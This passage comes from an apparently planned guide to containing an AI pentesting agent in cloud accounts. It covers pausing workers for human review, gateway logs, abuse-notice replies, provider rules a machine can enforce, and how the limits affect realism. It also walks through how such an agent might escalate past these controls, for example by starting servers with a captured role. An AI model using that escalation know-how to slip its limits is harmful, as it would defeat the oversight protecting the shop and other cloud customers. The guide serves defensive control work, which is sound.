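The launcher has to pause all 40 workers before it calls a person. If that person takes two minutes to answer, the workers could otherwise send 6,000 requests under the shared cap, or 144,000 without it. Pausing only the worker that found something would leave the others free to use what it found. The launcher also needs its own login to shut down the web server, because a program the agent left there could keep running after the gateway closes. Google likewise tells owners of a compromised project to stop the affected machine immediately.

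The person must then decide whether the agent has found the shop's mistake or the provider's. Suppose the junior employee's login can read the database settings, although the shop believes it can't. The employee may belong to a group that somebody forgot, or the program that compares permissions may contain an error. A flaw in the cloud service is less likely but possible. The person can check the settings and logs without letting the agent try again.

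If a flaw in the service still looks plausible, the run should end and the shop should report it. That satisfies Microsoft's rule on stopping and AWS's request for immediate contact, and it keeps the agent from testing Google's services. The program can pick out suspicious results, but it would miss a flaw that looks like ordinary permitted access, so the person on duty has to know the cloud well enough to notice anything odd in the agent's findings.

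### Logs and abuse notices

The gateway should record the time, worker, source address, target and credential for every request, with passwords hidden. At the full capped rate, a day's run produces 4.32 million entries, too many for a person to read. A program can check the entries against the list of permitted targets and send any that don't match to a person the same day. This helps the shop meet the 24-hour deadline for reporting flaws in AWS services, which AWS set in its 2022 policy.

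Commands sent from a server that the agent has taken over do not pass through the gateway, so the shop needs the providers' logs too. Azure Policy can require resources to send their logs to a central workspace, and a service control policy can stop anyone in the AWS account from switching logging off. Google recommends setting alerts on unusual activity in its logs. The shop should copy all three providers' logs to a place outside the accounts.

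The shop can prepare much of its reply to an abuse notice beforehand, but each provider handles the reply differently.

**AWS.** The shop replies to the email within 24 hours, without changing the subject line, and explains the cause and what it did to stop the activity. If AWS has already blocked something the shop needs for the fix, AWS says the reply should ask for access and promise to fix the problem immediately afterwards. If the account stops working and no notice has arrived, the shop should write to the Trust & Safety team from the root or security contact's address. AWS warns that its ordinary support staff can't help with suspected abuse.

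**Azure.** The shop sends Microsoft the consent letter and the part of the log that covers the reported activity.

**Google Cloud.** The shop appeals through the cloud console and gives a business justification. If the warning comes on a Friday, the answer to the appeal may not come until Tuesday.

Even a good reply may not resolve an abuse report quickly. In a comment under AWS's help article, one customer described months of back and forth over a report and complained of generic answers. The launcher should keep the run paused until the provider has replied, even if the shop is certain it followed the rules.

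### Which clauses a machine can enforce

| Clause | External limit | Can a machine enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only the customer's own systems (all three) | Network allowlists and organisation-level limits | Yes, if the lists are correct |
| No floods or excessive traffic (AWS, Microsoft) | Shared cap at the gateway, outbound block on servers | Yes, once someone has chosen a figure |
| No denial of service by other means (AWS, Microsoft) | Ban on stopping or deleting resources, cap on logins | In part, since one odd request can crash a server |
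| No effects on other customers (Google) | Isolated project, dummy suppliers | In part, since the shop may overlook a connection |
| No use of other people's secrets (Microsoft) | Sign-in program, outbound block | In part, since the program has to identify the owner |
| No retrieval of other people's secrets (Microsoft) | Search before the run, block on code repositories | In part, since a search can miss a key |
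| Give notice of a simulated event (AWS) | Launcher that checks the dates | No, someone has to classify the test |
| Recognise a flaw in the provider's service and stop (Microsoft) | Automatic pause after a suspicious success | No, someone has to judge the cause |

Even in the first two rows, a person has to get the list and the figure right.

### What the limits cost

A real intruder could ignore these limits. It could search the internet for the shop's leaked passwords, start new servers with a stolen role and send data anywhere. The agent in this plan can do none of that, so it may fail to reach the marked order in an application that a criminal would break into easily. The shop might then trust a weak application too much, and an AI developer who ran the same test might underestimate the model's abilities.

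Suppose the agent takes over the backup role but finds that the database accepts connections only from certain servers. It tries to start a new server in the right part of the network, and the service control policy blocks it. If the report includes only the fact that the agent did not reach the order, the shop will miss the most important finding, that the backup role could have provided a way into the database.

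The shop can recover some of this from the log. For every refused action, the report should list which limit stopped it and whether the application's own security would have stopped it too. A person can often work out the latter from the permissions. The result is still less certain than a completed attack, because the agent might have failed at the next step.

Some limits reduce the test's realism more than others. The rate cap makes a large scan or a long series of password guesses much slower, so the shop shouldn't compare the agent's total time with that of an uncapped attack. But the cap would hardly affect an intruder that sends as few commands as the one on AWS's decoy. The block on code repositories probably reduces realism more, because leaked passwords are a common way into real companies. The shop can compensate by planting an invented password in a copy of a repository inside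 the test environment.

The shop can also relax some limits in a second run, but those that protect outsiders have to stay, including the network blocks, the shared cap and the checks on found credentials. The shop has more flexibility over what the agent may create in the shop's own account. It could let the backup role start one small server, with the same outbound block as the others, and see whether the agent reaches the order. It should be slower to lift the ban on deleting the database. Google's rule may allow the deletion in an isolated project, but AWS and Azure could treat it as denial of service even though the shop owns the database.
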